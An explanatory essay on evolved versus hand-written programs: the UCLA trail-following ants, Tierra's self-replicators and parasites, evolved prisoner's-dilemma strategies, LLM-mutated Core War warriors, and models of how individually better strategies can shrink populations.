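An ant faces in one direction and senses only whether the cell directly ahead contains trail. In each time step it does one of four things, which are move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The ant erases the trail as it goes, so it can't follow the same cells back. Its score is the number of trail cells it reaches in 200 steps.

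The trail gets harder as it goes. It begins with three right turns and a left turn. Later, some corners have no corner cell, and some straight stretches are missing two cells. At the end, the cells are a chess knight's move apart.

An ant with so little sight needs some memory, and the group mostly analyzed ants controlled by a finite state automaton, which is a fixed set of numbered states with a table of instructions. For each state and each reading of the cell ahead, the table gives an action and the next state. An instruction might be "in state 3, if there is no trail ahead, turn right and go to state 4". The ant remembers only its current state. The group allowed up to 32 states, which took 453 bits to encode. They also evolved small neural networks with about the same amount of memory, which took somewhat longer to reach the same scores. Neither kind of controller learned during an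 ant's life.

The group's hand-designed ant has five states. It moves forward whenever it sees trail. When it doesn't, it turns right and looks again. After four turns without finding trail, it is facing its original direction, and it moves forward anyway and repeats the search from the next cell.

This rule is thorough but slow. To cross two missing cells on a straight stretch, the ant takes ten steps, eight of which are turns. An ant that kept going would take two. The hand-designed ant reaches 81 cells in the 200 steps allowed and needs 314 steps to finish the trail, 114 of them for the last eight cells.

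The genetic algorithm started with 65,536 random genomes. In the run that produced the group's best-known ant, the top 1 per cent of each generation became parents. Jefferson and colleagues named the champion of the starting population Hercules and the champion of generation 200 Joyner:

| Ant | States used | Score in 200 steps | Steps for the whole trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 5 | 81 | 314 |
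| Hercules, best of the random ants | 17 | 58 | Can't finish |
| Joyner, after 200 generations | 13 | 89 | 200 |

Hercules takes two steps per cell on some straight stretches, and it gets stuck at the first double gap. Joyner walks straight stretches at one cell per step and completes the trail on the last step allowed.

The group scored about 1.35 billion random automata to find out how rare good ants were. About 41 per cent scored zero, only ten reached a respectable 81, and none scored higher. Evolution typically produced an ant that scored 81 within 20 generations, after trying about 1.3 million ants.

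The last eight points took longer, because an ant could gain them only by saving steps earlier on the trail. In one typical run with automata, every generation from the 52nd on had perfect ants, but the average score was still only about 56 because the high mutation rate ruined many of the children of good parents. In a matching run with neural networks, the first perfect score came in generation 94.

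### Fitted to one trail

Every ant in every generation started from the same corner, faced the same way and walked the same trail. A general rule for following trails therefore had no advantage over one that worked only on this trail, and the evolved ants adapted to some of the trail's peculiarities.

Joyner, for example, turns right much faster than Hercules, and it makes the first left turn by turning right three times. The group had put three right turns before the first left turn to see whether evolution would favour efficient right turns. An ant that turned right slowly would have lost time on all three before it reached a left turn.

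Joyner also reuses its states in several places where they happen to work. The same sequence of three states takes it round a left turn with a missing corner, across both double gaps and over one of the knight's moves. Two other short sequences, used repeatedly, get it across the scattered cells at the end. Jefferson and colleagues describe the result as knowledge of the environment "compiled" into the organism.

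Evolution found a compact set of rules that suits this trail, which isn't quite the same as memorising a route. An automaton with 200 states could store one action per step and finish the trail without sensing anything. Joyner has only 13 states, which give it 26 instructions for 200 steps, so it has to reuse instructions many times and rely on its one bit of sight to choose between them.

Joyner also fitted the 200-step time limit. The score gives no credit for finishing early, so once an ant could reach the last cell on step 200, selection did not favour a faster one. The group notes that Joyner's right turns could still be quicker.

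Such habits may be of little use elsewhere. In *Perpetual Novelty*, a conference report, Kelly (1990) writes that when the UCLA group moved highly evolved ants to a new trail, the ants did badly at first. They improved with further evolution, but never reached a perfect score in the generations that the group ran. A fresh population that started as random ants did reach a perfect score, and in less time.

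The specialists predictably did badly on an unfamiliar trail, but it's more surprising that they were a worse starting point than random ants. Kelly's explanation is that they were stuck on a local peak. To become good at the new trail, they would first have had to lose abilities that still earned them points, and selection works against that. Another possible reason is that after many generations of breeding from a few winners, the ants had become too alike for selection to have much effect. Kelly gives no scores or number of trials, so the result deserves less weight than the published ones.

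### Did the UCLA designers lose?

The hand-designed and evolved ants weren't really competing. The designers made the trail so that their own five-state ant could get all the way round it, and used that ant to show that the task was possible and to gauge its difficulty. Evolution then adapted another ant to the same trail.

The evolved ant's margin of victory also depends on the time limit. The hand-designed ant could follow every part of the trail but was too slow to finish it in 200 steps. With 314 steps, both ants would have scored 89.

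Jefferson and colleagues presumed that a skilled person could design a perfect automaton for this trail in an hour or two. They don't report that anyone tried, but the estimate is plausible because they knew the trail well. Evolution spared people the work of designing the automaton, but it wasn't obviously quicker. At just under 30 seconds per generation, 200 generations take up to 100 minutes on a supercomputer with about 16,000 processors.

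The UCLA designers wrote one search routine for every kind of gap, even though they had drawn the trail and knew which gap came where. A person who wanted to win would have used that knowledge, for example by making the ant go straight across the double gaps before looking to the side. If this was a mistake, it also differed from Mitchell's, which was to overlook a clever way to use the environment.

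Leaving it out lowered their ant's score on the John Muir Trail by eight points, but it also made the ant less dependent on that trail. None of its five states is specific to a particular turn or gap, so it would probably do better than Joyner on a new trail with similar gaps and a generous time limit. The group could have tested this by running both ants on a few trails that weren't used to evolve or design them, but the paper reports scores for only one trail.

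## What happens when evolved and hand-written programs compete directly?

Robby and the UCLA ants worked alone, in surroundings that stayed the same whichever strategy they followed. When programs compete, each is part of the others' environment, and there may be no program that beats all the rest.

A victory for an evolved program therefore means little until we know which opponents it faced. It also matters whether the program met them while it was evolving, because it may then be fitted to them, much as the ants were fitted to one trail.

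### Ray's 80-instruction ancestor

In Tierra, the organisms are computer programs that copy themselves. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. He calls this memory the soup. Each program occupies a block of the soup and has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running for a short time. Once the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper begins deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but a program that makes errors moves up the queue. Mutations come from random changes to the bits in memory.

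Ray wrote one program by hand, the ancestor, and put a single copy of it into the soup. It has 80 instructions and reproduces as follows:

1. It finds the marker at its beginning and the marker at its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its own length.
2. It asks for an empty block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, a loop that copies one instruction at a time into the new block.
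4. It divides. The new block becomes a separate program with its own processor.

The markers are patterns made from two kinds of instruction, written 0 and 1, that do nothing when a processor runs them. These instructions make up 48 of the ancestor's 80. When a program jumps to another piece of code, the processor searches the surrounding memory for the right pattern instead of going to a numbered address.

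### How a parasite copies itself

The ancestor marks the start of its copy procedure with the pattern 1100 and the end of its program with 1110, so a one-bit mutation can turn the first marker into the second. A program with this mutation finds an end marker where its copy procedure starts, so it calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It copies only those 45, which leaves its child without a copy procedure.

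The 45-instruction child is a parasite that can't reproduce alone in the soup. But Tierra lets any program run another's code and only stops programs from writing in each other's memory. When the parasite calls for a copy procedure, the search continues beyond its own block, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If there is a complete program within that distance, the parasite's processor runs that program's copy procedure. The processor already contains the parasite's own address and length, so the procedure copies the parasite.

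The host suffers no direct damage, but it now has a competitor with little more than half as much to copy. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions that the system executed. Ray put some of the evolved programs together in new soups to see which would survive:

| Programs in the soup | Result |
|---|---|
| Ancestor (80 instructions) and parasite (45) | Both persist |
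| A resistant program (79) and the same parasite (45) | The parasite dies out |
| The same resistant program (79) and a later parasite (51) | Both persist |

The ancestor and the parasite persist because their numbers rise and fall in turn. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a host to use its copy procedure. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. A parasite may outbreed the ancestor for a while, but it would disappear without the ancestor or some other host.

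Later programs exploited the parasites' dependence on other programs' code. One of these hyper-parasites, as Ray calls them, had 80 instructions and differed from the ancestor in 19. When a parasite's processor entered a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, that code replaced the parasite's address and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites wiped out the parasites and took over the soup.

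This left a population of closely related programs, and some evolved 61-instruction forms that could reproduce only next to similar programs. Cheaters of 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between two of these neighbours and capturing the processor as it passed between them. Each new type did well because of the types already present. A cheater, for example, would have had nothing to exploit in a soup full of ancestors.

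### A faster copying loop

Evolution also produced programs that could do the ancestor's whole job more cheaply. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, measured how many processor cycles a program needed to make one copy of itself:

| Program | Length in instructions | Cycles per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written ancestor | 80 | 839 |
| Shortest evolved self-replicator | 22 | 146 |

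The evolved program is 5.75 times as efficient as the ancestor. The ancestor has 3.6 times as many instructions to copy, and it needs 10.5 cycles for each one, compared with about 6.6 for the evolved program.

In a much longer run, of 15 billion instructions, a program with a faster copying loop evolved. On each pass, the ancestor's loop copies one instruction, updates a counter and two addresses, checks whether the counter has reached zero and jumps back to the start. The evolved loop did the copying and updating three times per pass but the check and the jump only once, which programmers call unrolling the loop. This reduced the time to copy an instruction from ten cycles to six. It would have been five without another adaptation, which took three extra cycles per pass but doubled the program's share of processor time.

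Runs that differed only in their random numbers stopped at different program lengths, and some got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, unable to reach 22. Ray could also set how much processor time a program received based on its size. When he favoured large programs, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions.

Tierra's ancestor was a weak opponent because Ray wrote it to debug the simulator, so it only had to work. Ray says it is "not a particularly clever one" compared with what evolved. A programmer who wanted a fast replicator would probably have shortened the markers and unrolled the loop, since both changes are fairly obvious. Tierra is good evidence that evolution can greatly improve a working first draft, but it didn't test evolution against a programmer who was trying to win.

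The evolved programs also never faced opponents from outside the soup. Every program descended from the same ancestor, through a lineage that had evolved alongside that ancestor's other descendants. Adding a second hand-written replicator to an evolved soup would have tested whether the evolved programs could cope with something unfamiliar.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Contests with a wider choice of human opponents come from a game that researchers use to study cooperation. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The usual points for a player are:

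| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the opponent does, but two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. In the iterated version, the same players meet for many rounds, so each can respond to what the other did earlier.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments around 1979 for strategies that people had submitted as computer programs. Tit for Tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's previous move.

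Axelrod later used a genetic algorithm to look for other strategies, an experiment Mitchell describes in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*. Each strategy based its moves on the previous three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and one bit in the genome for each history determined whether to cooperate or defect. Since there is no history at the start of a match, six more bits encoded three imaginary earlier rounds. The resulting 70 bits allowed about 10^21 different strategies.

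Axelrod measured a strategy's fitness by its average score against eight human-written strategies he had chosen to represent the tournament entries. Most of the evolved strategies resembled Tit for Tat in returning cooperation and punishing defection. Some scored substantially higher than Tit for Tat by exploiting one of the eight opponents, though this meant less cooperation with some of the others.

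These strategies were scored against the same eight opponents used to select them. Defecting early earned them extra points against those eight, but could have lost them points against an opponent that punished early defection severely. Tit for Tat had a harder test, since its author had to submit it without knowing exactly what the other entrants would send.

### A tournament of 176 strategies

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against a much larger collection. They used the Axelrod library, open-source software that holds classic strategies, past tournament winners and contributions from more than 50 people. Their main tournament had 176 strategies. Each played 200 rounds against every other, and they repeated the tournament 50,000 times to reduce the effect of chance.

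Trained strategies took the first 11 places. An evolutionary algorithm produced eight of them, and the other three came from a particle swarm, a search in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. By default, the evolutionary algorithm ran for 500 generations with a population of 40, of which the best 10 survived each generation.

The table gives average points per round for some of the leaders, with and without noise. In the noisy tournament, each move had a 5 per cent chance of changing into its opposite.

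| Strategy | Origin | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Evolved | 2.955 | Not in the top 15 |
| Automaton with 16 states | Evolved | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| Neural network, trained with noise | Evolved | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| Desired Belief Strategy | Human | 2.857 | 2.573 |
| Omega Tit for Tat | Human | 2.841 | 2.387 |

Without noise, the margins are small. The winner led the best hand-written strategy by about 0.1 points per round, or 20 points in a 200-round match. Mutual cooperation gives 3 points per round, and most good strategies came close to that by cooperating with each other.

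The winning lookup table has 64 entries, as many as there were histories in Axelrod's genomes. Axelrod's strategies based each move on both players' last three moves, while the newer one uses both players' last two moves and the opponent's first two moves of the match. Harper and colleagues found that such tables generally did better when they included the opening rounds, probably because an opponent's opening helps identify its strategy.

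The hand-written Desired Belief Strategy won when there was noise. It builds a model of its opponent and was designed for games in which some moves are accidents. It is much more complicated than Tit for Tat and took six times as long to run as the noise-trained automaton. Its lead depended on the amount of noise, and with its usual settings it didn't win at 1 per cent.

Tit for Tat never won any of the 50,000 noise-free tournaments. It also can't outscore an opponent in a single match, because it never defects first, but that doesn't explain its poor results, since a strategy can win few matches and still score well overall. The evolved lookup table came first on points with only about 48 match wins. A strategy that always defects won about 162 of its 175 matches but missed the top 15 on points, because constant defection leaves both players with low scores.

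The evolved strategies had already trained against most of their tournament opponents. There were some exceptions, because most of the training used an earlier version of the strategy library that lacked the Desired Belief Strategy and several others. Harper and colleagues don't give separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar opponents, so it isn't clear how much the evolved strategies' advantage shrinks against new ones.

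Most of the human authors had no comparable chance to practise. They wrote their strategies for other tournaments or to explore an idea, sometimes decades before this field of opponents existed. Harper and colleagues conclude that people seem to struggle to design complex strategies for this game. That may be true, but a fair test would give a person the same opponents and as many practice matches as they wanted.

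### Taking over a population

A tournament ranks strategies by their points, and nothing happens to the losers. In Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, strategies spread or disappeared according to their scores. The study used the Moran process, a simple model of a population whose size never changes:

1. Every member plays a match against every other member.
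2. The program picks one member to be a parent. Members with higher total scores have proportionally higher chances.
3. A copy of the parent replaces a member picked at random.
4. This repeats until all members have the same strategy.

Knight and colleagues tested all pairs of 164 strategies in populations of up to 14. They measured how often a strategy took over when it started as a single invader, and how often it survived against one.

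They also evolved three new strategies, TF1, TF2 and TF3, for this process. The fitness function was a new strategy's chance of taking over a population when it started as half of that population. Two of the three evolved a handshake, a fixed opening by which copies of a strategy can identify each other. Nobody had written the handshake into the strategies or the fitness function. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects. If its opponent has made the same three moves, TF1 then cooperates unless the opponent later defects. It defects against nearly every other opponent. Two copies lose only two points each from the handshake, in the round where both defect.

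These are the results for populations of 14, averaged over all opponents:

| Strategy | Origin | Takes over as a single invader | Keeps out a single invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton with 16 states | Evolved for tournament points | 21.0% (1st) | Below 95.8% |
| TF3, no handshake | Evolved for takeovers | 18.5% (16th) | 95.9% (13th) |
| TF1, handshake | Evolved for takeovers | Below 18.5% (46th) | 99.7% (2nd) |
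| Collective Strategy, handshake | Human | Below 18.5% (23rd) | 99.8% (1st) |
| Luck alone | | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The strategy that came third in the big tournament was the best invader but wasn't among the top 16 at resisting invasion. A tournament winner can have this weakness for two reasons. First, it mostly plays other strategies in a tournament, but once established in a population it mostly plays copies of itself. Second, letting an opponent score well does it no harm in a tournament, but in a population every point the opponent earns improves the opponent's chance of being the next parent.

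A simplified example shows how much a handshake can help. Suppose 13 members of a population and one invader all cooperate with anyone who cooperates. Both players then score 3 points per round in every match, so nobody has an advantage and the invader takes over by luck in 1 case out of 14.

Now suppose the 13 residents have a handshake. They score 3 with each other and 1 with strangers, ignoring the small cost of the handshake itself. The invader would score 3 with a copy of itself, but to begin with there are no copies, so it averages 1 point per round. Each resident averages (12 × 3 + 1) / 13, or about 2.85. More generally, when there are i invaders, the averages are:

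- invader: (3(i − 1) + (14 − i)) / 13
- resident: (i + 3(13 − i)) / 13

Let rₖ be the resident's average divided by the invader's when there are k invaders. A single invader then takes over with probability 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…r₁₃), or about 1 in 215. The residents therefore keep the invader out 99.5 per cent of the time, close to what TF1 and TF2 achieved in the simulations.

Handshaking also makes a strategy a poorer invader. A single TF1 in a population of other strategies has no copies of itself to recognise, and its early defection spoils its chance of cooperating with the residents. The best invaders in large populations never defected first.

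People had thought of the handshake before evolution found it. The Collective Strategy, which was designed for evolving populations, has an even shorter one, in which it cooperates once and then defects. It was the best at keeping out invaders in every population size from 2 to 14, so in this case a designer with the right goal did slightly better than evolution.

TF1, TF2 and TF3 had trained against 150 opponents from the library. Each then faced 163 others in the study, so at least 13 were new to it, but again there are no separate results for the new ones. The strategies evolved for tournaments faced mostly familiar opponents, but the test was different from their training, which had rewarded points rather than takeovers.

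### Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs, called warriors, try to crash each other. In the usual version, the warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and take turns executing one instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including those holding its opponent's code. If it writes a DAT instruction where the opponent is about to execute, the opponent's process ends. A warrior can protect itself by running many processes at once, because the opponent then has to stop them all.

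Some warriors scatter DAT instructions through memory, some search for the enemy before they attack, and others keep copying themselves to new places. As in rock-paper-scissors, warrior A can beat B, which beats C, which beats A.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, mutate their code, because random changes usually break it. They gave the model a short manual of the game's language and an existing warrior, and asked it to change the code in a way that might improve it. They then tested the result in battle. They sorted warriors by how many processes each started and how much memory each reached, and kept the best of each kind to avoid ending up with many versions of one idea.

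Warriors earned fitness for staying alive and for outliving others. In every time step, the surviving warriors shared a fixed amount of fitness equally. In a two-warrior fight, a warrior that destroyed its opponent halfway through would score 1.5, and the loser 0.5.

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues took 294 warriors written by people and evolved a separate opponent for each, with 1,000 mutations per opponent:

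| Warriors | Share of the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|
| One warrior from the model, no evolution | 1.7% defeated, on average |
| Eight warriors from the model, no evolution | 22.1% defeated by at least one |
| All the evolved warriors together | 89.1% defeated by at least one, 96.3% defeated or tied |
| One evolved warrior | 27.9% defeated or tied, on average |

The 96.3 per cent figure means that, for nearly every human-written warrior, evolution could find a warrior that at least drew with it after 1,000 attempts aimed at that one opponent. The 27.9 per cent figure is the better guide to how a single evolved warrior performs against unfamiliar opponents, since it had trained against only one of the 294.

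The second experiment was meant to produce warriors that could do well against many opponents. Each of its 96 runs began with one human-written warrior and evolved a warrior to beat it. Each later round evolved a new warrior to do well against all the earlier ones, including the human-written one. The team also tried versions in which new warriors faced only the most recent champions. Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were 77 per cent less common when new warriors faced ten previous champions instead of one.

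Kumar and colleagues then tested the evolved warriors one-on-one against 317 human-written ones. On average, the share of human-written warriors that an evolved warrior could defeat or tie rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior defeated 80.13 per cent of them and tied with a few more. The team chose this warrior to show what the method could produce, so its result isn't typical.

Of the contests here, this one has the best test against unfamiliar opponents. The paper calls the 317 human warriors unseen without saying whether they include the 96 that started the runs. Any overlap would matter little, because each run used only one human warrior and evolved all the other opponents, so a warrior had trained against at most one of the 317. A greater worry is that the language model may have been trained on some of these programs, since the team collected them from public code repositories.

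Evolved and hand-written programs are also harder to separate here than in Tierra. Each round's search started from the previous champions, which by the paper's definition include the human warrior that opened the run, so some evolved warriors may be improved versions of a person's program. The language model also brought in a good deal of human knowledge about programming, whereas Ray's mutations were random.

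A program that beats 80 per cent of human warriors may still be worse than the best of them. A public collection will contain beginners' work as well as champions, and a strong human warrior might also beat 80 per cent of it. Kumar and colleagues don't report how the human warriors did against each other. Running all 317 human warriors through the same test would show how many, if any, rank above the evolved one.

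## Why can a plan that is best for each individual be worse for the population?

In the study by Knight and colleagues, every population stayed the same size, so a strategy could succeed only by replacing others. In a world like Ackley's, the population can grow or shrink, and a strategy that works well for each agent may leave fewer agents overall. This can happen when agents eat food faster than it grows back, all take the same risk, or have genomes that mutation easily breaks.

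### Better foragers, fewer of them

Suppose agents live on a food that grows back from whatever they leave uneaten, as grass does. Ecologists use a consumer-resource model for this. It follows the amount of food, R, and the number of agents, N, which change per unit of time by these amounts:

- food: rR(1 − R/K) − aRN
- agents: eaRN − mN

The food grows at rate rR(1 − R/K), where K is the most food the world can hold and r is the growth rate per unit of food when food is scarce. Total growth is fastest when R is half of K, and slow when there is little food or the world is nearly full. The agents eat food at rate aRN, where a is the share of the food that one agent finds and eats per unit of time. They turn what they eat into new agents with efficiency e, and they die at rate m.

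The world settles where neither quantity changes. Births match deaths when eaR = m, so the food settles at

R* = m/(ea)

The food's growth matches what the agents eat when r(1 − R/K) = aN, so the population settles at

N* = (r/a)(1 − R*/K)

Now take r = 1, K = 1,000 and m/e = 4, where m/e is the amount an agent has to eat per unit of time for births to keep up with deaths.

| Foraging rate, a | Food left, R* | Food eaten per unit of time | Agents, N* |
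|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 800 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.008 | 500 | 250 | 62.5 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 90 | 22.5 |

Doubling *a* from 0.02 to 0.04 makes every agent a better forager and cuts the population from 40 to 22.5. These better foragers keep the food so scarce that it grows back at 90 units instead of 160, and each agent still needs 4.

Better foraging can also raise the population. Going from 0.005 to 0.008 raises it from 40 to 62.5, because the slower foragers left the world so full of food that little more could grow. Improvement raises the population until the agents have brought the food down to half of K, and lowers it after that. A designer can't tell whether the food is above or below that level by watching one agent forage.

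An individual still gains by being the better forager. If one agent with a = 0.04 joins 40 agents with a = 0.02 when the food stands at 200, it eats 8 units while the others eat 4. Its descendants multiply until the food falls to 100, where the slower foragers get only 2 units each and die out. The remaining agents then eat 4 units each, the same as the original agents did, so the advantage lasts only while there are slower foragers to take food from.

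The outcome can depend on where the food grows. OpenABM's *Replication of ECEC model* simulates foragers that eat plants with the same growth curve. The fitter foragers can eliminate the restrained ones, but when the plants are laid out differently, the restrained foragers survive and the others disappear. This does not establish whether natural selection favours such restraint in general.

### When food doesn't grow from what is left

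The calculation depends on how food grows back. In the version of Ackley's world that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt, a new plant needs empty space but no parent plant, so eating one plant only makes room for another.

A simple formula for this kind of growth is S(1 − R/K), where S is the amount of food that would sprout per unit of time in an empty world. The agents' equation stays the same, so R* is still m/(ea), and each agent still eats m/e. The population is then the food supply divided by what each agent eats:

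N* = (eS/m)(1 − R*/K)

With S = 200 and the other values as before, the population settles at 200 × 0.8 / 4 = 40 when a = 0.02 and at 200 × 0.9 / 4 = 45 when a = 0.04. Under this rule, the improvement that nearly halved the population in the grass-like world raises it by an eighth.

This is evidence against overuse as an explanation of Ackley's result, at least if his plants grew the way plants do in the rebuilt version.

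### How a small population dies by chance

A population of 22 is more likely to die out than one of 40, even if it looks just as healthy for a long time. Suppose a drought kills each agent with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that it kills them all is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent, for a population of 40 and 0.9^22, or about 9.8 per cent, for a population of 22, which is more than six times as high.

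*Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022) points out that any finite population subject to chance, even a large one, will eventually go extinct. Its size greatly affects how long it lasts.

The drought calculation assumes that each agent lives or dies independently. If a single event kills either all of them or none, 40 agents are no safer than 22.

### The same bad season for everyone

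When agents share the same risks, a plan with a better average can also be worse for the population. Suppose agents can either spend all their energy on children straight away or keep a reserve, and good and bad seasons are equally likely. Agents that spend everything multiply their numbers by 1.6 in a good season and by 0.6 in a bad one, when many starve. Agents that keep a reserve multiply by 1.05 in every season.

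| | Spend it all | Keep a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Average multiplier per season | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Geometric mean of the multipliers | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 agents after 10 good and 10 bad seasons | 665 | 2,653 |

An agent that spends everything can expect 1.10 descendants next season, against 1.05 for the alternative, so a designer who compares averages will choose that plan. But a population's growth over many seasons is the product of the seasonal multipliers. Under this plan, one good and one bad season together multiply the population by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.96, is the constant seasonal multiplier that would have the same effect, and because it is below 1, the population shrinks.

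The average of 1.10 is correct. Over many separate worlds, the average population after 20 seasons would be about 6,700, far more than the reserve-keepers reach. But a few worlds with long runs of good seasons account for most of that average. The population would end up smaller than it started in about 59 per cent of worlds, and larger than the reserve-keepers' in only about 25 per cent, a share that falls to about 2 per cent after 200 seasons.

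The result holds when all the agents face the same season. If each agent had its own luck, about half of a large population would do well each season, and the population would grow by a factor of close to 1.10 per season. Spending everything would then be better for the population too.

Most worlds lie in between. If the world has two regions with independent seasons, and the agents spread evenly over both before each season, the geometric mean of the riskier plan is about 1.04. With four regions it is about 1.07, which is better than keeping a reserve. So whether the riskier plan shrinks or enlarges a population can depend on the size of the map.

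In Ackley's world, a disaster that hit everyone at once would have had to come from the other inhabitants. Plants in the rebuilt version sprout cell by cell, so bad luck with food is mostly local. A surge in carnivores would come closer to harming everyone at once. A creature edited to leave its tree for distant food might do well while carnivores were few, then die along with most of the others when there were many.

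### Children that don't work

An agent's score covers only its own life. The score may be high even when many of the agent's children inherit a damaged genome and die, and the population does badly as a result.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, treat a strain's growth as the product of two numbers: how fast its members copy themselves, and what share of the copies can live and reproduce. A strain that copies at 1.2 with half of its offspring intact grows at 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. One that copies at 1.0 with 70 per cent intact grows at 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.70, so the slower copier wins. (These are relative rates, so a value below 1 doesn't mean that a strain is shrinking.)

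The share of intact offspring depends on the mutation rate. Wilke and Adami assume that it equals e^(−αμ), where e is the base of natural logarithms, μ is the mutation rate and α is larger for a more fragile strain. Halving the mutation rate then replaces each share by its square root:

| Mutation rate | Fast, fragile strain | Slow, robust strain |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 × 0.50 = 0.60 | 1.0 × 0.70 = 0.70 |
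| Half as high | 1.2 × 0.71 = 0.85 | 1.0 × 0.84 = 0.84 |
| Zero | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Neither strain has the advantage when the two products are equal. If the fast strain copies s times as fast, this happens at a mutation rate of ln(s) divided by the difference between the strains' values of α. In an example from the paper, the fast strain copies 1.1 times as fast and the values of α are 0.4 and 0.2, so the slow strain wins once the mutation rate exceeds 0.48.

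Mutational robustness is the degree to which a genome still works after random mutation. Biologists often picture it as the shape of a hill, where height is an organism's copying speed and a step in any direction is a mutation. A fragile genome stands on a narrow peak, where most steps lead steeply down, while a robust one stands on a lower but flatter hill, where its mutated children copy nearly as fast as their parent. The name "survival of the flattest" comes from this flatter hill.

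*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that fitness still matters in survival of the flattest, despite the name, because robustness is a component of fitness just as copying speed is. At high mutation rates, an organism that copies itself more slowly but has sturdier offspring leaves more descendants, so it isn't making a sacrifice.

### The 2001 experiment

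Wilke, Adami and three colleagues tested the idea in 2001 with Avida, a system of self-copying computer programs. Avida is similar to Tierra, but each program has its own cell that other programs can't overwrite. The programs compete for processor time, and faster copiers leave more offspring.

In the first of the experiment's two stages, the team evolved two strains from each of 40 ancestors for 1,000 generations, one at a low mutation rate and one at a rate four times as high. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, give the rates as 0.5 and 2 mutations per genome each time a program copied itself. The strains evolved at the low rate tended to copy faster.

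For the second stage, the team picked the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. Without mutations, the fast strain in each pair copied itself at least 50 per cent faster than the slow one, and in two pairs it was more than ten times as fast. The team then had the two strains in each pair compete in one world at various mutation rates.

In all 12 pairs, the fast strain won when mutations were rare, and the slow strain drove it to extinction when mutations were common. In one pair that Wilke and Adami show in detail, the slow strain began to win at about 1.25 mutations per genome. They could predict this point from how quickly each strain's average fitness fell as the mutation rate rose, but not from the copying speed of the best individual alone.

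Claus Wilke told Caltech that the choice is a trade-off between copying speed and robustness, and that the organisms with the best combination win. The experiment gives good evidence of such a trade-off, because mutation rate was the only planned difference in how the two strains of each pair evolved. Choosing the pairs with the largest speed differences made the test harder for the slow strains, but it also left the other 28 pairs out of the contests.

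Both strains started these contests in large numbers. A robust strain that arises naturally has to start from one mutant, which copies more slowly than its neighbours. Wilke and Adami report that such a mutant can still take over, provided the strain it founds grows faster overall. The mutant's own copying speed has little effect on its chances.

### Does the effect hold up?

Comas and colleagues repeated the contests with the same 12 pairs, starting each contest with equal numbers of both strains and running it for 50 generations. Avida gives every organism a random priority at the start so that they don't all copy themselves at the same moment. The 2001 experiment had used one set of priorities for all contests between the same two strains. When Comas and colleagues kept those sets, they got much the same results.

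With new random priorities for every contest, the slow strains usually needed more mutation to win. For populations of 3,600, the average switch-over rate rose from 1.39 to 2.05 mutations per genome. The rate rose in eight pairs, stayed the same in two and fell in one, while the remaining pair had no clear pattern. The main finding held, but the exact rates depended on how priorities were assigned, a seemingly minor detail of the set-up.

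These mutation rates are high. Comas and colleagues doubt that the effect occurs in RNA viruses, because even these viruses, which mutate unusually quickly, have about one mutation or fewer per genome each time they copy themselves. Wilke and Adami had also conceded that virologists had no clear experimental proof of the effect, though they saw plenty of indirect signs that organisms evolve robustness.

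Being robust doesn't guarantee a win. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes contests between simulated populations with similar overall replication rates, one on a steep hill and the other on a flat one. The steep populations won every pairing but one. In the exception, the steep population was already close to the mutation rate at which it could no longer maintain its genetic information. The flat populations also contained many more parasites, a difference that copying speed and robustness alone don't explain.

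Another difference from Ackley's creatures is that a strain can die out in an Avida world without the total number of programs falling, because the winner's offspring fill the empty cells. The contests therefore show which strain takes over, not how many agents a world can support.

The food model supplies the missing step. Suppose that only a share Q of newborn agents work, and that the rest die before they eat anything. An agent then has to eat 4/Q units instead of 4 for working births to keep up with deaths. In the grass-like world with a = 0.02, the results are as follows:

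| Share of children that work, Q | Food left | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 286 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 30 |

So mutation damage can shrink a population even with no competitor present. It also leaves more food uneaten, whereas overuse leaves less.

### Are genomes written by people more fragile?

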